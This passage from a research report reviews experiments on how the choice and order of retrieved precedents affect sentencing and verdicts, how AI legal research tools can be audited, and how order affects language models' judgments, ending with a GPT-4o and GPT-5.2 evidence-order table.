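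*Best to Be Last* analysed a larger set of court records (386,109 decisions by US immigration judges on asylum requests and 20,796 jury decisions from 18th-century London) and found that decisions became more lenient later in a sequence. This is the opposite of the result in the two experiments with paired cases, but it doesn't contradict the Cook County result, which concerns the effect of one extreme case rather than a case's position in a sequence. Together, these studies give us no general rule for predicting how one case will affect the next.

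A precedent in a search list may also affect a judge much less than a case the judge has handled. A murder case often stays on a Cook County judge's docket for a year or more, and the judge may hear evidence and arguments in person before choosing the sentence. A judge who finds a murder precedent may read only a few pages about a crime that another court dealt with years ago.

### Why a trial differs from a search list

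A court hears both sides before it decides, and the experiments on evidence copied this by asking participants to read or watch everything. A judge with a list of search results can stop after the third case, so the cases below it may not affect the ruling. A recency effect among people who finish the material could therefore become a primacy effect when some people stop early.

We can estimate how many early stoppers this would take, because two of the studies also recorded opinions halfway through. In Maegherman and colleagues' study, students who had seen two pieces of incriminating evidence rated guilt at 71.2 on average, while those who had seen two pieces of exonerating evidence rated it at 27.0. If the students had stopped there, the gap would have been 44 points in favor of the evidence they saw first. Once both groups had seen everything, the gap was 10 points in favor of the evidence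 they saw last.

Let x be the share of readers who stop halfway, H the gap at that point, and R the recency gap at the end. The overall advantage for the side that comes first is

A = x × H − (1 − x) × R

This is zero when x = R / (H + R). With the students' ratings, x is 10 / 54, or about 19%. If more than about one reader in five stopped halfway and decided from what they had read, the side at the top would have the overall advantage.

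The same calculation works for convictions in the second study by Engel and colleagues, among participants who said which way they were leaning.

| Study | Gap halfway, favoring the first side (H) | Gap at the end, favoring the last side (R) | Share of early stoppers that cancels recency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maegherman and colleagues, ratings of guilt | 44 points | 10 points | 19% |
| Engel and colleagues, convictions | 49 points | 25 points | 34% |

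These percentages are only rough guides for precedents. They come from criminal evidence in which one side filled the whole first half, and they hold only if people who stop early are otherwise like people who continue. But many users of a search tool could easily stop that early, since the Chinese legal searchers rarely went past the first page of results.

The 44-point gap comes from people who had seen different evidence, so it resembles a selection effect. If judges read all eight cases on a short list, only the smaller recency effect would remain, and it may not apply to precedents.

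A judge can also go back to an earlier case, which may weaken the recency effect. Engel and colleagues didn't allow this. Order made no detectable difference in Imhoff and Nickolaus's sentencing experiment, where students could turn back to the first demand. But the Polish judges had the whole case in a printed booklet at home and still gave more weight to the second half, so being able to look back may not be enough to prevent the effect.

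Finally, judges don't have to read a list from top to bottom. A judge who recognizes the name of the third case may open it first and finish with the case at the top. A recency effect would then favor the top case, and a researcher who recorded only the ranking would mistake it for a primacy effect.

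## Do the cases put in front of legal readers change what they decide?

The experiment closest to a test of an AI research tool gave readers different search results for the same dispute. It tested the effect of which cases readers saw, not the order in which they saw them. In *Investigating the Influence of Legal Case Retrieval Systems on Users' Decision Process*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) recruited 94 criminal-law students in China who were in, or about to start, a master's or doctoral program. Of the 94, 82 had passed the national judicial exam.

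### Light lists and harsh lists

Each student played the judge and sentenced four defendants, one each for injury, robbery, rape and murder. The researchers told the students each defendant's crime and which provisions applied, so the students only had to choose the punishment. For each defendant, the students also received six past cases as search results.

To build the lists, Wang and colleagues took the 30 cases that a research dataset ranked highest for each defendant. They sorted these cases by sentence and split them into the ten lightest, the ten in the middle and the ten heaviest. A light list had three of the lightest cases and three from the middle, a harsh list had three from the middle and three of the heaviest, and a control list had two from each group. The researchers assigned lists at random for each crime, so a student could see a harsh list for robbery and a light one for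 rape. Students took about 75 minutes on average, and the researchers excluded five who finished in under 30 and analysed the other 89.

The table gives the average sentences in months, next to the sentence the real court imposed. The p-values compare the harsh list with the light one.

| Crime | Real sentence | Light list | Control list | Harsh list | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injury | 7 | 6.7 | 5.7 | 7.3 | 0.56 |
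| Robbery | 42 | 32.9 | 37.1 | 49.6 | below 0.0001 |
| Rape | 39 | 30.5 | 34.0 | 38.7 | 0.005 |
| Murder | 156 | 136.5 | 135.1 | 161.5 | 0.044 |

Students who saw the harsh list gave the robber 51% more time than those who saw the light list, with a median sentence of 48 months rather than 24. The difference was 27% for rape and 18% for murder. For injury, average sentences did not differ significantly between any two lists. For robbery, rape and murder, the harsh list also led to significantly longer sentences than the control list, but the light list never led to significantly shorter ones.

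In the injury task, ten students chose supervision or short-term detention, the lightest punishments available for the crime. Oddly, none of them had seen the light list. Four had seen the control list and six the harsh one. A gap this large between the light and harsh lists (0 of 27 students against 6 of 32) would arise by chance only about 3% of the time.

Wang and colleagues interviewed all ten, and each said the retrieved cases had influenced them. Some saw similarities to the retrieved cases that seemed to justify a lighter punishment. Others thought their defendant had done much less harm than the people in the retrieved cases, who had received less than a year in prison. The second group's reasoning is a contrast effect, which may partly explain why the harsh list didn't raise the average for injury.

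### How much the sentencing experiment proves

The researchers ran 12 tests, three for each crime, and did not adjust for the number of tests. If the tests were independent and the lists had no effect, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 46%. To account for this, the Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of 0.0042. Only the p-value for the comparison of the harsh and light lists for robbery falls below it. The p-value for the same comparison for rape is 0.0048, just above the threshold.

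Bonferroni is a strict standard, though. Six of the 12 p-values are below 0.05, when chance alone would produce 0.6 on average, and in all six the harsh list led to longer sentences. If the researchers had planned to compare only the harsh and light lists, they would have run four tests with a threshold of 0.0125, and the results for both robbery and rape would have passed. Choosing that comparison after seeing the results is less convincing. The effect on robbery sentences is probably real, and the evidence on murder is weak.

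One of the reported p-values also looks wrong. For murder, the averages for the light and control lists differ by only 1.5 months, yet the article reports p = 0.20. A gap of 25 months between groups of similar size has a p-value of 0.044, so a gap of 1.5 months should have a p-value close to 1. The mistake doesn't affect the comparisons with the harsh list.

A more serious problem is that the heavier sentences probably came with graver facts. Suppose robbers who made threats got two years and robbers who used knives got eight. A student who compares facts as well as sentences would learn from either list the usual sentence for a robbery without a knife, and would give about the same sentence after both. If the student gives a longer sentence after the harsh list, the number probably influenced them more than the facts did.

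But suppose the robberies were all alike and some courts were simply stricter. A student who follows the stricter courts is then trying to treat like cases alike, as a judge should. Wang and colleagues can't separate these explanations, because their lists differ in both facts and sentences. Separating them would have required showing everyone the same facts and changing only the sentences.

The students were also not judges. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that most law students have no practical experience or standard training in sentencing, and that a real court also considers factors such as local economic conditions and criminal policy. A judge who has sentenced hundreds of robbers has a usual sentence in mind before seeing any search results, so six cases may influence that judge less. But the German judges in the anchoring experiments also had sentencing experience, and the prosecutors'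 demands still influenced them.

A real tool could produce lists like these by chance. If it picked six of the 30 cases at random, it would leave out all ten of the heaviest 6.5% of the time and all ten of the lightest equally often, so about 13% of lists would be missing one end of the range. The figure could be higher if the tool ranks cases by something related to severity, such as citation counts if courts cite serious cases more often.

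### The same cases with different defendants

Several of the same researchers then tested a subtler kind of bias in *Gender Biased Legal Case Retrieval System on Users' Decision Process* (Zhang, Ai and colleagues, 2024). They asked 72 people with a background in criminal law to sentence defendants for injury, arson and embezzlement from an employer. For each crime, everyone read the same six past cases with the same sentences, and only the genders of the defendants in those cases changed. In the most one-sided lists, the three lighter sentences went to men and the three heavier ones to women, or the reverse.

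Zhang and colleagues found no significant tendency for readers to follow the pattern by sentencing men more leniently after lists that were lenient to men. For embezzlement, the averages went the other way, with male defendants getting 128 months after lists that were lenient to men and 116 months after lists that were harsh on them.

The data can't support the researchers' conclusion that developers needn't worry about gender bias in search results. They compared groups of 11 to 13 people. Sentences for embezzlement typically varied by about 24 months within a group, so the experiment could reliably detect only a difference of roughly 28 months or more. It would probably have missed a bias that added a year to women's sentences.

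In questionnaires, participants who had seen skewed lists were more likely to suspect gender bias than those who had seen balanced ones. But they suspected age and regional bias about as often, though the researchers had introduced neither. A judge may therefore sense that something is wrong with a list without knowing what to correct for.

### Irish cases on Wikipedia

Both Chinese experiments used invented tasks, but the Wikipedia trial mentioned earlier provides evidence from real judgments. In *Trial by Internet*, Thompson, Flanagan and colleagues had 154 new articles written, mostly by law students, about decisions of the Irish Supreme Court. Only nine of the court's decisions had Wikipedia articles when the project began in early 2019.

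The researchers paired decisions by year, area of law, earlier citations and media coverage, and the same person wrote the articles on both decisions in a pair. They published one article from each pair, chosen at random, and held back the other. The 77 published articles had received 56,733 views by January 2022. A web search for the name of one of these cases nearly always returned the new article first.

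A Wikipedia article about a decision raised the number of times Irish courts cited that decision by 0.064 a month, or 39% of the earlier monthly average, after allowing for the change among decisions without articles. That is about three-quarters of a citation a year for each decision, or 59 for all 77. The Irish Times' *Research suggesting Wikipedia may influence legal reasoning of Irish judges ‘clearly wrong’* gives the increase as more than 20%. Both figures are compatible with the data, because working back from the p-value of 0.026 gives a range of about 5% to about 73% for the true increase.

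Most of the increase came from the High Court, where many cases begin. Its judges cited the decisions 0.050 more times a month, while Thompson and colleagues found no measurable change in the Court of Appeal or the Supreme Court. *User-generated content shapes judicial reasoning* (Thompson, Luo and colleagues, 2024), a later version of the study, suggests that judges with heavy caseloads may rely more on convenient sources. That is plausible, but a busier court probably also produces more citations, which makes an increase there easier to detect.

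Judicial sources in Ireland rejected the findings. One High Court source told The Irish Times that judgments rest on the authorities and submissions that the parties put before the court, "not on a Google search or Wikipedia". The source said the researchers had ignored the books of authorities and written arguments that the parties give the judge. The source added that well-known cases appear in many places, so a citation doesn't prove that the judge read about the case on Wikipedia. Former judicial assistants were just as dismissive, and one had never known a judge to use Wikipedia for a judgment.

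Because the decisions given Wikipedia articles were chosen at random, they were about as well known as the decisions without them, so fame can't explain why only one group gained citations. But the extra citations could still have come through the parties' lawyers. If a lawyer found a decision on Wikipedia and put it in the book of authorities, the judge could cite it without ever having visited the site.

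Thompson and colleagues argue that judges or their clerks used Wikipedia directly. They reason that if lawyers had been the ones using it, both sides would have found helpful cases there, and judges would have followed some and rejected others. A judge looking for support would add only approving citations. The researchers found that approving citations rose by 0.023 a month, while negative ones barely changed.

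However, only 2% of the citations were negative. At the earlier average, the 77 decisions together would have received about three negative citations a year. An increase of 39% would have added about one, too few to distinguish from chance. Even the test that compares the two kinds of citation directly gives p = 0.07. So we can't tell from these figures whether the judges or the lawyers did the searching.

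The judgments also became more similar in wording to the Wikipedia articles about the decisions they cited, even after the researchers removed quotations from the articles. This suggests that somebody was using the students' descriptions and not just following a link to the original decision. That person may have been a lawyer whose wording the judge then adopted.

Who searched may not matter much for an AI research tool, because lawyers use such tools too. The articles made some decisions easier to find and understand, and courts cited those decisions more. But the researchers didn't measure whether any party won because of it.

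### One precedent and 299 judges

Other researchers have given judges different precedents and compared who won. In *Are There Common/Civil Law Differences and Precedent Effects in Judging* (Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues, 2020), 299 judges from Argentina, Brazil, China, France, Germany, India and the United States decided an appeal at the UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The trial court had convicted a general of aiding war crimes because he supplied an army that committed them. The judges had to decide whether that was enough for a conviction, or whether he must have directed his help specifically at the crimes.

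They had up to 55 minutes. The computer gave them an agreed statement of facts, a brief from each side, the tribunal's statute, the trial judgment and one precedent. As Spamann et al. (2021), in *Judges in the Lab*, note, this was a horizontal precedent, from the tribunal's own appeals court. The researchers assigned each judge one of three:

- an unfavorable precedent, which held that help need not be specifically directed at the crimes
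- a weakly favorable precedent, which included specific direction in its definition of aiding, although the result hadn't depended on it
- a strongly favorable precedent, which acquitted a defendant who had done exactly the same things

The last of these was the tribunal's real decision in the case the experiment was based on, with the names and setting changed. The American judges, who took part first, saw only the other two.

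The researchers also varied the defendant, who was either a regretful, conciliatory Croat or a hateful Serb nationalist. These differences had no legal bearing on guilt. Finally, every judge read instructions that used 10, 25 or 40 years as an example and then chose a prison sentence, even if they had voted to acquit.

The precedents influenced judges no more than a few irrelevant details did. Judges given a precedent that strongly favored the defendant upheld the conviction six percentage points less often than judges given an unfavorable one (p = 0.16). With a weakly favorable precedent, the difference was five points (p = 0.19). The defendant's character made a difference of nine points (p = 0.06), and judges who saw an example of a longer sentence tended to choose longer sentences (p < 0.01).

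The result is less certain than it sounds. Spamann and colleagues measured the effect of precedent with an odds ratio:

odds ratio = [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] / [p₂ / (1 − p₂)]

Here p₁ is the share of judges who uphold the conviction under the unfavorable precedent, and p₂ is the share under the strongly favorable one. A ratio of 1 means no effect. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.7 to 4.0. If 80% of judges uphold the conviction under the unfavorable precedent, a ratio of 4.0 means 50% do under the favorable one, and a ratio of 0.7 means 85% do. The data are therefore consistent with anything from a small effect in the wrong direction to one that would change three verdicts in ten.

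The judges' legal traditions didn't explain the result. American and Indian judges come from systems with binding precedent, yet the Americans upheld the conviction slightly more often under the weakly favorable precedent than under the unfavorable one. Every Indian judge who saw the strongly favorable precedent also upheld the conviction. The difference was larger, at 10 or 11 points, among judges who mentioned the precedent in their reasons, but this could also be due to chance.

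The experiment is weak evidence of how judges treat a binding decision from a higher court, such as the 1974 decision in the mould dispute. A trial judge who ignores that decision risks a reversal, a risk the judges in the experiment did not face. Spamann and colleagues accept that lower courts follow clear rulings from higher courts, such as the US Supreme Court's 2015 decision on same-sex marriage. They suspect that precedent has little effect when no earlier case is directly on point, which is when a judge would most need a research tool. The experiment only partly supports that suspicion, because its strongest precedent was directly on point.

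Unlike the Chinese students, the judges also had two short briefs that summarized the precedent and gave reasons for and against following it. In all seven countries, judges tended to read the facts and both sides' briefs before the precedent itself.

### Chinese and American judges

The precedent seemed to matter in one country, China. *Precedent and Chinese Judges* (Liu, Klöhn and Spamann, 2019) reports results for 48 judges from Zhejiang province. Among those given the unfavorable precedent, 18 of 21 (86%) upheld the conviction, compared with 14 of 17 (82%) given the weakly favorable one and 4 of 10 (40%) given the strongly favorable one (p = 0.02 for the comparison of all three).

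The precedent influenced the judges' decisions, but only 14 of the 48 (29%) mentioned it in their written reasons. Among those who didn't mention it, the difference in decisions between judges given different precedents was about the same. The judges spent an average of 2.9 minutes on the precedent and 0.8 minutes on the statute, and about two-thirds opened the precedent first. Chinese courts generally aren't allowed to cite ordinary precedents as the basis of a judgment, so the judges may have been following their usual practice of using earlier cases without saying so.

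A group of ten judges, six of whom voted to acquit, is too small to rely on. The Chinese judges were also one of seven national groups. If precedent had no effect in any country, there would still be about a 13% chance of a p-value of 0.02 or lower in at least one. The Chinese result is a good reason to run a larger experiment in China, but it doesn't outweigh the weak result for all 299 judges.

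Spamann and Klöhn (2016) published the American part of the experiment first, in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*. They found no detectable effect of the precedent, but the rate at which judges upheld the conviction differed by 45% between the two defendants. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and policy but never mentioned the defendant's character. The study had only 32 judges, so its estimates are imprecise, and the gap between the defendants shrank to nine points once judges from the other countries joined. The American and Chinese papers report parts of the larger experiment, so we shouldn't count them as separate evidence.

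In a separate experiment, *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought* (2024), Klerman and Spamann gave 61 US federal judges 50 minutes to decide a more familiar dispute, about a car accident. The researchers registered their plan in advance and found at best weak evidence that the law affected the decisions. This time, sympathy for one of the parties had no detectable effect either, which is another reason to doubt the large gap in the first American study.

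The experiment in *Law Matters Less Than We Thought* (Spamann and Klerman 2023) varied which state's law the judge should apply and how the judge should choose it, not a list of precedents. The older approach is a rule that applies the law of the place where the accident happened, while the modern one is a standard that applies the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute. Judges who were supposed to use the modern standard tended to decide as if the old rule applied. If judges bring their own habits to a question, changing the material in front of them may have less effect than researchers expect.

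### Risk scores

Courts have more experience with software that scores defendants than with AI research tools. *Man and machine*, a 2026 review by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, concludes that such scores have had at most modest effects on sentencing and on pretrial decisions such as bail. Judges often override the scores.

Part of the reason may be that the scores aren't very accurate. The review cites an analysis of six tools that courts use before trial. If we pick one defendant who goes on to miss court or reoffend and one who doesn't, these tools give the first a higher score 64% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Judges also have information that the tools lack, such as whether the defendant has shown remorse, and they may care about aims other than prediction, such as deterrence.

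A score can change a decision only if it differs from the judge's initial view and the judge then follows it. For example, if a tool's score differs from the judge's view in 25% of cases and the judge overrides it in 70% of those, it changes 7.5% of decisions. Even a very accurate tool would have no effect on a judge who always overrode it.

A court can measure the effect directly by providing the score in some cases, chosen at random, and withholding it in the rest. Thompson and colleagues cite a field experiment from Philadelphia, published in 1984, that tested the effect of giving courts information on how likely bail applicants were to abscond.

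The modest effect of scores is only weak evidence about research tools, because a judge can reject a score that seems wrong but can't object to the omission of a precedent they don't know about. The review also excludes legal search by design.

### Sentences, verdicts and citations

The studies conflict less than they seem to, because they measured different kinds of decision. The Chinese students chose a number, and each of the six cases they saw included one. The 299 judges had to uphold or reverse a conviction, and a precedent changes that decision only for a judge who is close to undecided. When the same judges chose a prison sentence, an example number did affect them, as research on anchoring would predict. So in the mould dispute, a different list of cases would probably change how much the tenant gets more easily than whether the tenant wins.

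Another difference is the role of lawyers. Nobody told the students that the robberies on the harsh list were worse than the one they were sentencing, as a defence lawyer would have done. So the effect might be smaller in court than in Wang and colleagues' study, at least when both sides have good lawyers. More of it might remain when a party has no lawyer, or when the judge searches after the arguments have ended and neither side can respond to the results.

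The Wikipedia experiment measured only citations, which can change while outcomes stay the same. Suppose judges decide 1,000 mould disputes and tenants win 600. Then a tool starts showing one tenant-friendly case more prominently, and the number of rulings that cite it rises from 100 to 139. If the judges had already made up their minds and were looking for support, tenants will still win 600, despite the 39% rise in citations.

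Outcomes can also change without a change in citations. The Chinese judges seem to have followed a strong precedent that most of them didn't mention, while the American judges wrote about a precedent that had no detectable effect on them. A researcher who had only the written reasons would have concluded that precedent mattered more to the Americans. Judges have to justify their decisions in terms that the legal system accepts, so we can't tell from a citation, or the lack of one, whether the tool's choice of cases changed the ruling.

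None of these experiments presented the same list of cases in two orders, but we can use the robbery result to estimate how large an order effect might be if it worked only by changing which cases people read. If a tool found nine robbery cases, three with light sentences, three with middling ones and three with heavy ones, it could list them from lightest to heaviest or from heaviest to lightest. A reader who stopped after six cases would have read the equivalent of Wang and colleagues' light list in the first order and their harsh list in the second.

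The average sentences for those two lists were 16.7 months apart. If 30% of readers stop after six cases and the rest read all nine, reversing the order would change the average sentence by about five months (0.30 × 16.7). This assumes that the robbery result holds for judges, which nobody has tested.

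## How can a tool be audited without judges, and what have such audits found?

A court can check whether its own research tool produces one-sided lists by running searches and examining the results. This is called an output audit. It requires no judges, and it provides information about the court's own tool that the experiments on sentences and citations can't. Outsiders have little choice but to work from the output, because publishers keep most details of their ranking secret. For example, the Harvard Library Innovation Lab notes that Fastcase ranks cases on sixteen factors and that Westlaw's ranking takes into account citations and how later courts have treated a case, but that the weight of each factor is unknown.

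### Collecting the lists

An auditor should start by choosing legal questions like those judges ask, including close disputes, before seeing any results. The best model for the next steps is Mart's *The Algorithm as a Human Artifact* (2017), which predates today's AI tools. Mart ran 50 searches in each of six American case databases and compared the top ten results, 3,000 in all. She limited each search to the published decisions of one court or group of courts, so the six databases searched almost the same cases and any differences between the lists came mainly from the software.

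The date of a search also matters. In 2013, Mart searched four of the databases for "right to receive information", a concept in US constitutional law, and she repeated the search in 2016.

| Database | Cases from the 2013 top ten that were still there in 2016 |
|---|---|
| Google Scholar | 10 |
| Westlaw | 7 |
| Lexis Advance | 3 |
| Fastcase | 0 |

Courts had decided only three of the 20 new cases since the first search, so most of the change came from the software. An auditor who tests one tool in March and another in October could mistake an update for a difference between the tools.

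An AI tool can give different results for the same search on the same day. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) tested language models on 500 hard questions drawn from US appeals in which one judge had dissented. Each model was asked every question 20 times in identical words, with the settings that should make its answers most consistent. Claude 3.5 named different winners on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. These models are old, but the result is a good reason to repeat every query in an audit.

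The number of repeats needed depends on the tool. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models compare pairs of answers to general, non-legal tasks, 50 times each. On average, it took 11 runs for the majority verdict to match the verdict from all 50 runs 95% of the time.

The auditor should then reword each question, both neutrally and from each side's point of view. In the mould dispute, the tenant might say that the landlord let the flat become unfit to live in, while the landlord might say that the tenant abandoned the lease. Suppose two runs of the same question share nine of their top ten cases on average, two neutral wordings share eight, and the two sides' versions share five. The slant then accounts for about three of the five cases that differ between the sides' versions. Without the neutral versions, the auditor would blame the slant for changes that any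 rewording can cause. In Yagubyan's test, switching to an equivalent set of instructions changed the majority verdict in 25% of the cases tested.

For every run, the auditor saves the whole list and any written summary, along with the date, the filters and the exact query. Outsiders usually can't see the candidate set, but they can approximate it by combining the results of many differently worded searches in several databases.

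Legal experts then label each case for relevance, whether it is binding, and which side won. They should not know the case's rank or which tool found it, since they might otherwise assume that a case ranked first is relevant. Mart's research assistants ran the searches themselves, so they could see the ranks. She gave them a written description of what would count as relevant for each search, but they still agreed only moderately, scoring 0.50 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. An audit therefore needs at least two experts for each case and a way to settle their disagreements.

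### Measuring how two lists differ

The simplest measure is the overlap of the top ten, which is the share of cases that appear on both lists. It ignores order, so a list and its exact reverse have an overlap of 100%. Rank-biased overlap takes order into account by comparing the lists at every depth. Let A(d) be the number of cases that appear in the top d places of both lists, divided by d. For lists of ten,

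RBO = [A(1) + p × A(2) + p² × A(3) + … + p⁹ × A(10)] / [1 + p + p² + … + p⁹]

The auditor chooses p, a number between 0 and 1, and a lower p gives more weight to the top of the list. The original formula has no fixed length, but this version stops at rank ten and gives identical lists a score of 1. With p = 0.9, a list and its reverse score only 0.25.

Google Scholar's results for "right to receive information" show how the two measures differ. The same ten cases appeared in 2013 and 2016, so the overlap is 100%. But the first and second cases had swapped places, as had the sixth and seventh, and the ninth and tenth. The rank-biased overlap is 0.82, and most of the drop from 1 comes from the swap at the top.

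In Mart's full study, about 40% of the cases in a database's top ten appeared in none of the other five databases, and only about 7% appeared in all six. Her full breakdown implies that two databases picked at random shared slightly under three of their top ten cases. The Harvard Library Innovation Lab gives a similar figure. When it compared only Lexis and Westlaw, 72% of the cases were unique.

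In the 2013 search, 16 of the 28 cases that only one database returned were relevant. Two judges who used different databases could each have missed relevant cases that the other saw.

Mart's figures also bear on the argument that rank is information. In Westlaw, 77.6% of the top five cases and 67.0% of the top ten were relevant, which means that only about 56% of the cases ranked six to ten were. A judge therefore had some reason to start at the top. In Google Scholar, 46.0% of the top five and about 43% of the next five were relevant, so the order within the top ten indicated very little about relevance.

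Mart didn't record which party won each case, so we can't tell whether any database favored one side. Her study also predates AI research tools, and the databases have changed since.

### Which side gets the exposure

To look for a lean towards one side, an auditor can compare its share of the exposure with its share of the cases:

exposure share = total exposure of that side's cases / total exposure of all cases on the list

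In the earlier list of ten, the tenant's cases fill the top five places and the landlord's fill the bottom five. With the same illustrative exposure figures, the tenant's cases get 2.70 of the 3.30 total exposure, or 82%, although they make up 50% of the list. If the relevant cases in the candidate set are also evenly split, the tenant's share of exposure is 32 percentage points higher than its share of the relevant cases.

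If they aren't evenly split, the auditor can separate order from selection:

total gap = (exposure share − share of the list) + (share of the list − share of the candidate set)

Suppose tenants won only six of the 15 relevant cases in the candidate set, or 40%. The total gap is then 42 points, of which 32 come from the order of the list and 10 from the choice of cases.

A single list proves little, because with these exposure figures, a randomly ordered list of five cases for each side would typically miss an even split by about 14 points. If the auditor averages the gap over 50 unrelated questions with lists like this, chance would rarely produce an average above four points in either direction. The auditor should also report the size of the gap on individual questions, because opposite leans can cancel out in the average.

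Even a consistent gap may have a good explanation if, for example, the tenant's cases are binding or their facts are closer to the dispute. The auditor can adjust for this by calculating the exposure each side would get if the tool ranked cases by the experts' labels and ordered equally relevant cases at random.

Suppose the experts rate three of the tenant's cases and one of the landlord's as highly relevant, and the other six as somewhat relevant. Ranking by relevance would put the four highly relevant cases in the top four places, where the average exposure is 0.61, and the rest in the bottom six, where it is 0.14. The tenant's side would then get 3 × 0.61 + 2 × 0.14 = 2.1 of the 3.30, or 64%. So relevance explains about 14 of the 32 points. The other 18 must have another cause, such as a setting that favors recent cases.

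This adjustment depends on accurate labels. If experts agree no more than Mart's assistants did, some of the unexplained 18 points could come from labelling mistakes. Experts who sympathise with tenants might also rate the tenant's cases as more relevant, which would make a biased ranking look justified.

### What researchers have tested in AI research tools

Nobody seems to have published a version of Mart's comparison for AI research tools. The best-known test, the Stanford study of errors mentioned earlier (*Hallucination-Free?*, 2024), didn't examine which precedents the tools chose or how they ordered them.

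A more recent Stanford study, *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026), gives some idea of how much the products differ in what they find. The researchers tested tools for comparing the statutes of all 50 US states with 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance, such as whether a given state has a certain program. They checked the answers against a report by government lawyers. Westlaw AI was right 58% of the time and Lexis+ AI 64%.

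Westlaw AI found 91% of the provisions that the lawyers had listed, but only half of the provisions it reported were on their list. Lexis+ AI found 29% of the listed provisions, and 69% of those it reported were on the list. A judge using Westlaw AI would have had to discard many irrelevant provisions, while one using Lexis+ AI would have missed most of the relevant law. This difference is in which statutes the tools selected, so we can't assume that they differ as much with precedents.

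The study also shows how hard it is to run a fair audit. Westlaw AI accepted only 300 characters per query, compared with 5,000 for Lexis+ AI, so the researchers had to cut the background information they gave Westlaw AI. Lexis+ AI's answer sometimes depended on whether they asked about every state at once or only a few.

The answer key also had errors. A third tool, STARA, scored 83% at first, but many of its apparent mistakes were provisions that the government lawyers had missed, and correcting for these raised its score to 92%. Some of the researchers had helped build STARA, and they made these corrections only for STARA, so the scores of the two commercial tools might also be too low.

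An auditor should also check whether a tool overlooks cases because of where the key passage appears in the judgment. *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In-or Learned from Data?* (2026) compared versions of a search model whose training data had the answers in different parts of the text. With only the search model changed, the accuracy of the final answers varied with the position of the relevant passage, in line with each version's training. Training on answers spread evenly through the text removed most of this effect. The test used general questions, but the same bias could matter for judgments, which are long and may not state the holding until near the end.

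### Shuffling what the language model reads

If a tool also writes a summary, the auditor can test the language model behind it by changing the order of the cases the model receives. This is easier than testing judges, because the auditor can rerun the model from scratch on the same dispute as often as needed. The auditor usually needs the vendor's help, though, since customers can't rearrange the model's input.

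*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) reports a similar test with legal arguments. The test used 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland on which the judges had disagreed. Twenty configurations of various models read an argument for each side and picked the winner. Swapping the order of the parties and their arguments changed the choice of winner in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the model.

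Some of those changes would have happened without the swap. If a model picks its usual winner in a fraction c of runs, two runs in the same order will disagree about 2 × c × (1 − c) of the time, or less if its inconsistency is concentrated in a few cases. One set-up of Gemini 3.1 Pro, given no arguments to read, picked its usual winner 92% of the time, so two runs could disagree up to 15% of the time. Its winner changed in only 11% of trials after the swap, which could be ordinary variation. One set-up of Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 97% consistent, so two runs should disagree at most 6% of the time, but its winner changed in 18% of trials after the swap, which looks like a real order effect.

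By this rough standard, ordinary variation could explain the changes in five of the 20 set-ups. The comparison is imperfect because the models may be more or less consistent when they have arguments to read. An auditor can avoid this problem by running each order many times. Suppose the model sides with the tenant in 18 of 20 runs when the tenant's case comes first, and in 12 of 20 when the landlord's does. The order then seems to change how often the model sides with the tenant by 30 percentage points, but with so few runs the true figure could be much smaller or larger.

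The direction of the effect also varied between models. Of the 20 set-ups, three significantly favored the party listed first and five significantly favored the party listed second. So an auditor can't assume that a model will give more weight to the top case just because people open it more often.

Models are much less sensitive to order when a question has one clear answer. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) shuffled the answer choices in the American law school admission test. The most advanced models changed their answers on only 0.5% to 6.2% of the questions, and none of the models became significantly more or less accurate. An audit of legal questions with clear answers could therefore miss an order effect that appears in close disputes.

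### Position effects in retrieved lists

Neither of those tests gave the models search results. Researchers have studied search results more directly in retrieval-augmented generation, though mostly with general questions. In *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025) first ran a controlled test, moving one useful passage around a list of five. A small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, answered correctly 82.7% of the time when the passage came last, 80.8% when it came first and 79.0% when it came second.

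The effect nearly disappeared with lists from a real search system. For the largest model Cuconasu and colleagues tested, accuracy was 74.3% with passages in ranked order, 74.4% in reverse order and 74.6% in random order. They explain that search systems also place misleading passages near the top, so when a model gives the top passages more weight, the harm from the misleading ones offsets the benefit from the good ones. In legal research, a misleading result might be a case about a mouldy flat that was decided on a missed court deadline.

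This is some reassurance for courts, but average accuracy can stay the same even when some answers become right and others become wrong. An auditor should count how many individual answers change, as Suttle and Lillis did.

Results differ in other recent studies on how much models favor certain positions. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) found that models relied more on the first documents in a ranked list, but about equally on all positions when the list was shuffled. This suggests that, at least with short lists, the models favored the first documents because they were better and not because they came first. *Lost at the End* (2026) reports a bias towards early passages in systems that answer questions about images, and cites evidence that the direction of the bias in text-only systems depends on the model family.

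*Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) examined how political bias passes from retrieved documents into a model's answer, which is closer to the problem of one-sided precedents. A biased document's influence depended on its position and on the model. Each position mattered less as the list grew longer, so a model may be less sensitive to the top case when it receives eight cases than when it receives three.

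### Evidence order in GPT-4o and GPT-5.2

In the test of evidence order mentioned earlier, Bessis and colleagues gave both models English translations of the six criminal cases that Polish judges and others had rated in the study by Wojciechowski and colleagues. Each model gave 720 final ratings under the basic instructions, which closely followed those given to people. The table shows the average guilt ratings, on a scale from 1 to 10, when the reader gave only one rating at the end.

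| Reader | Exonerating evidence last | Incriminating evidence last | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.54 | 4.77 | 1.23 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.79 | 5.02 | 0.23 |
| People | 4.54 | 5.38 | 0.84 |

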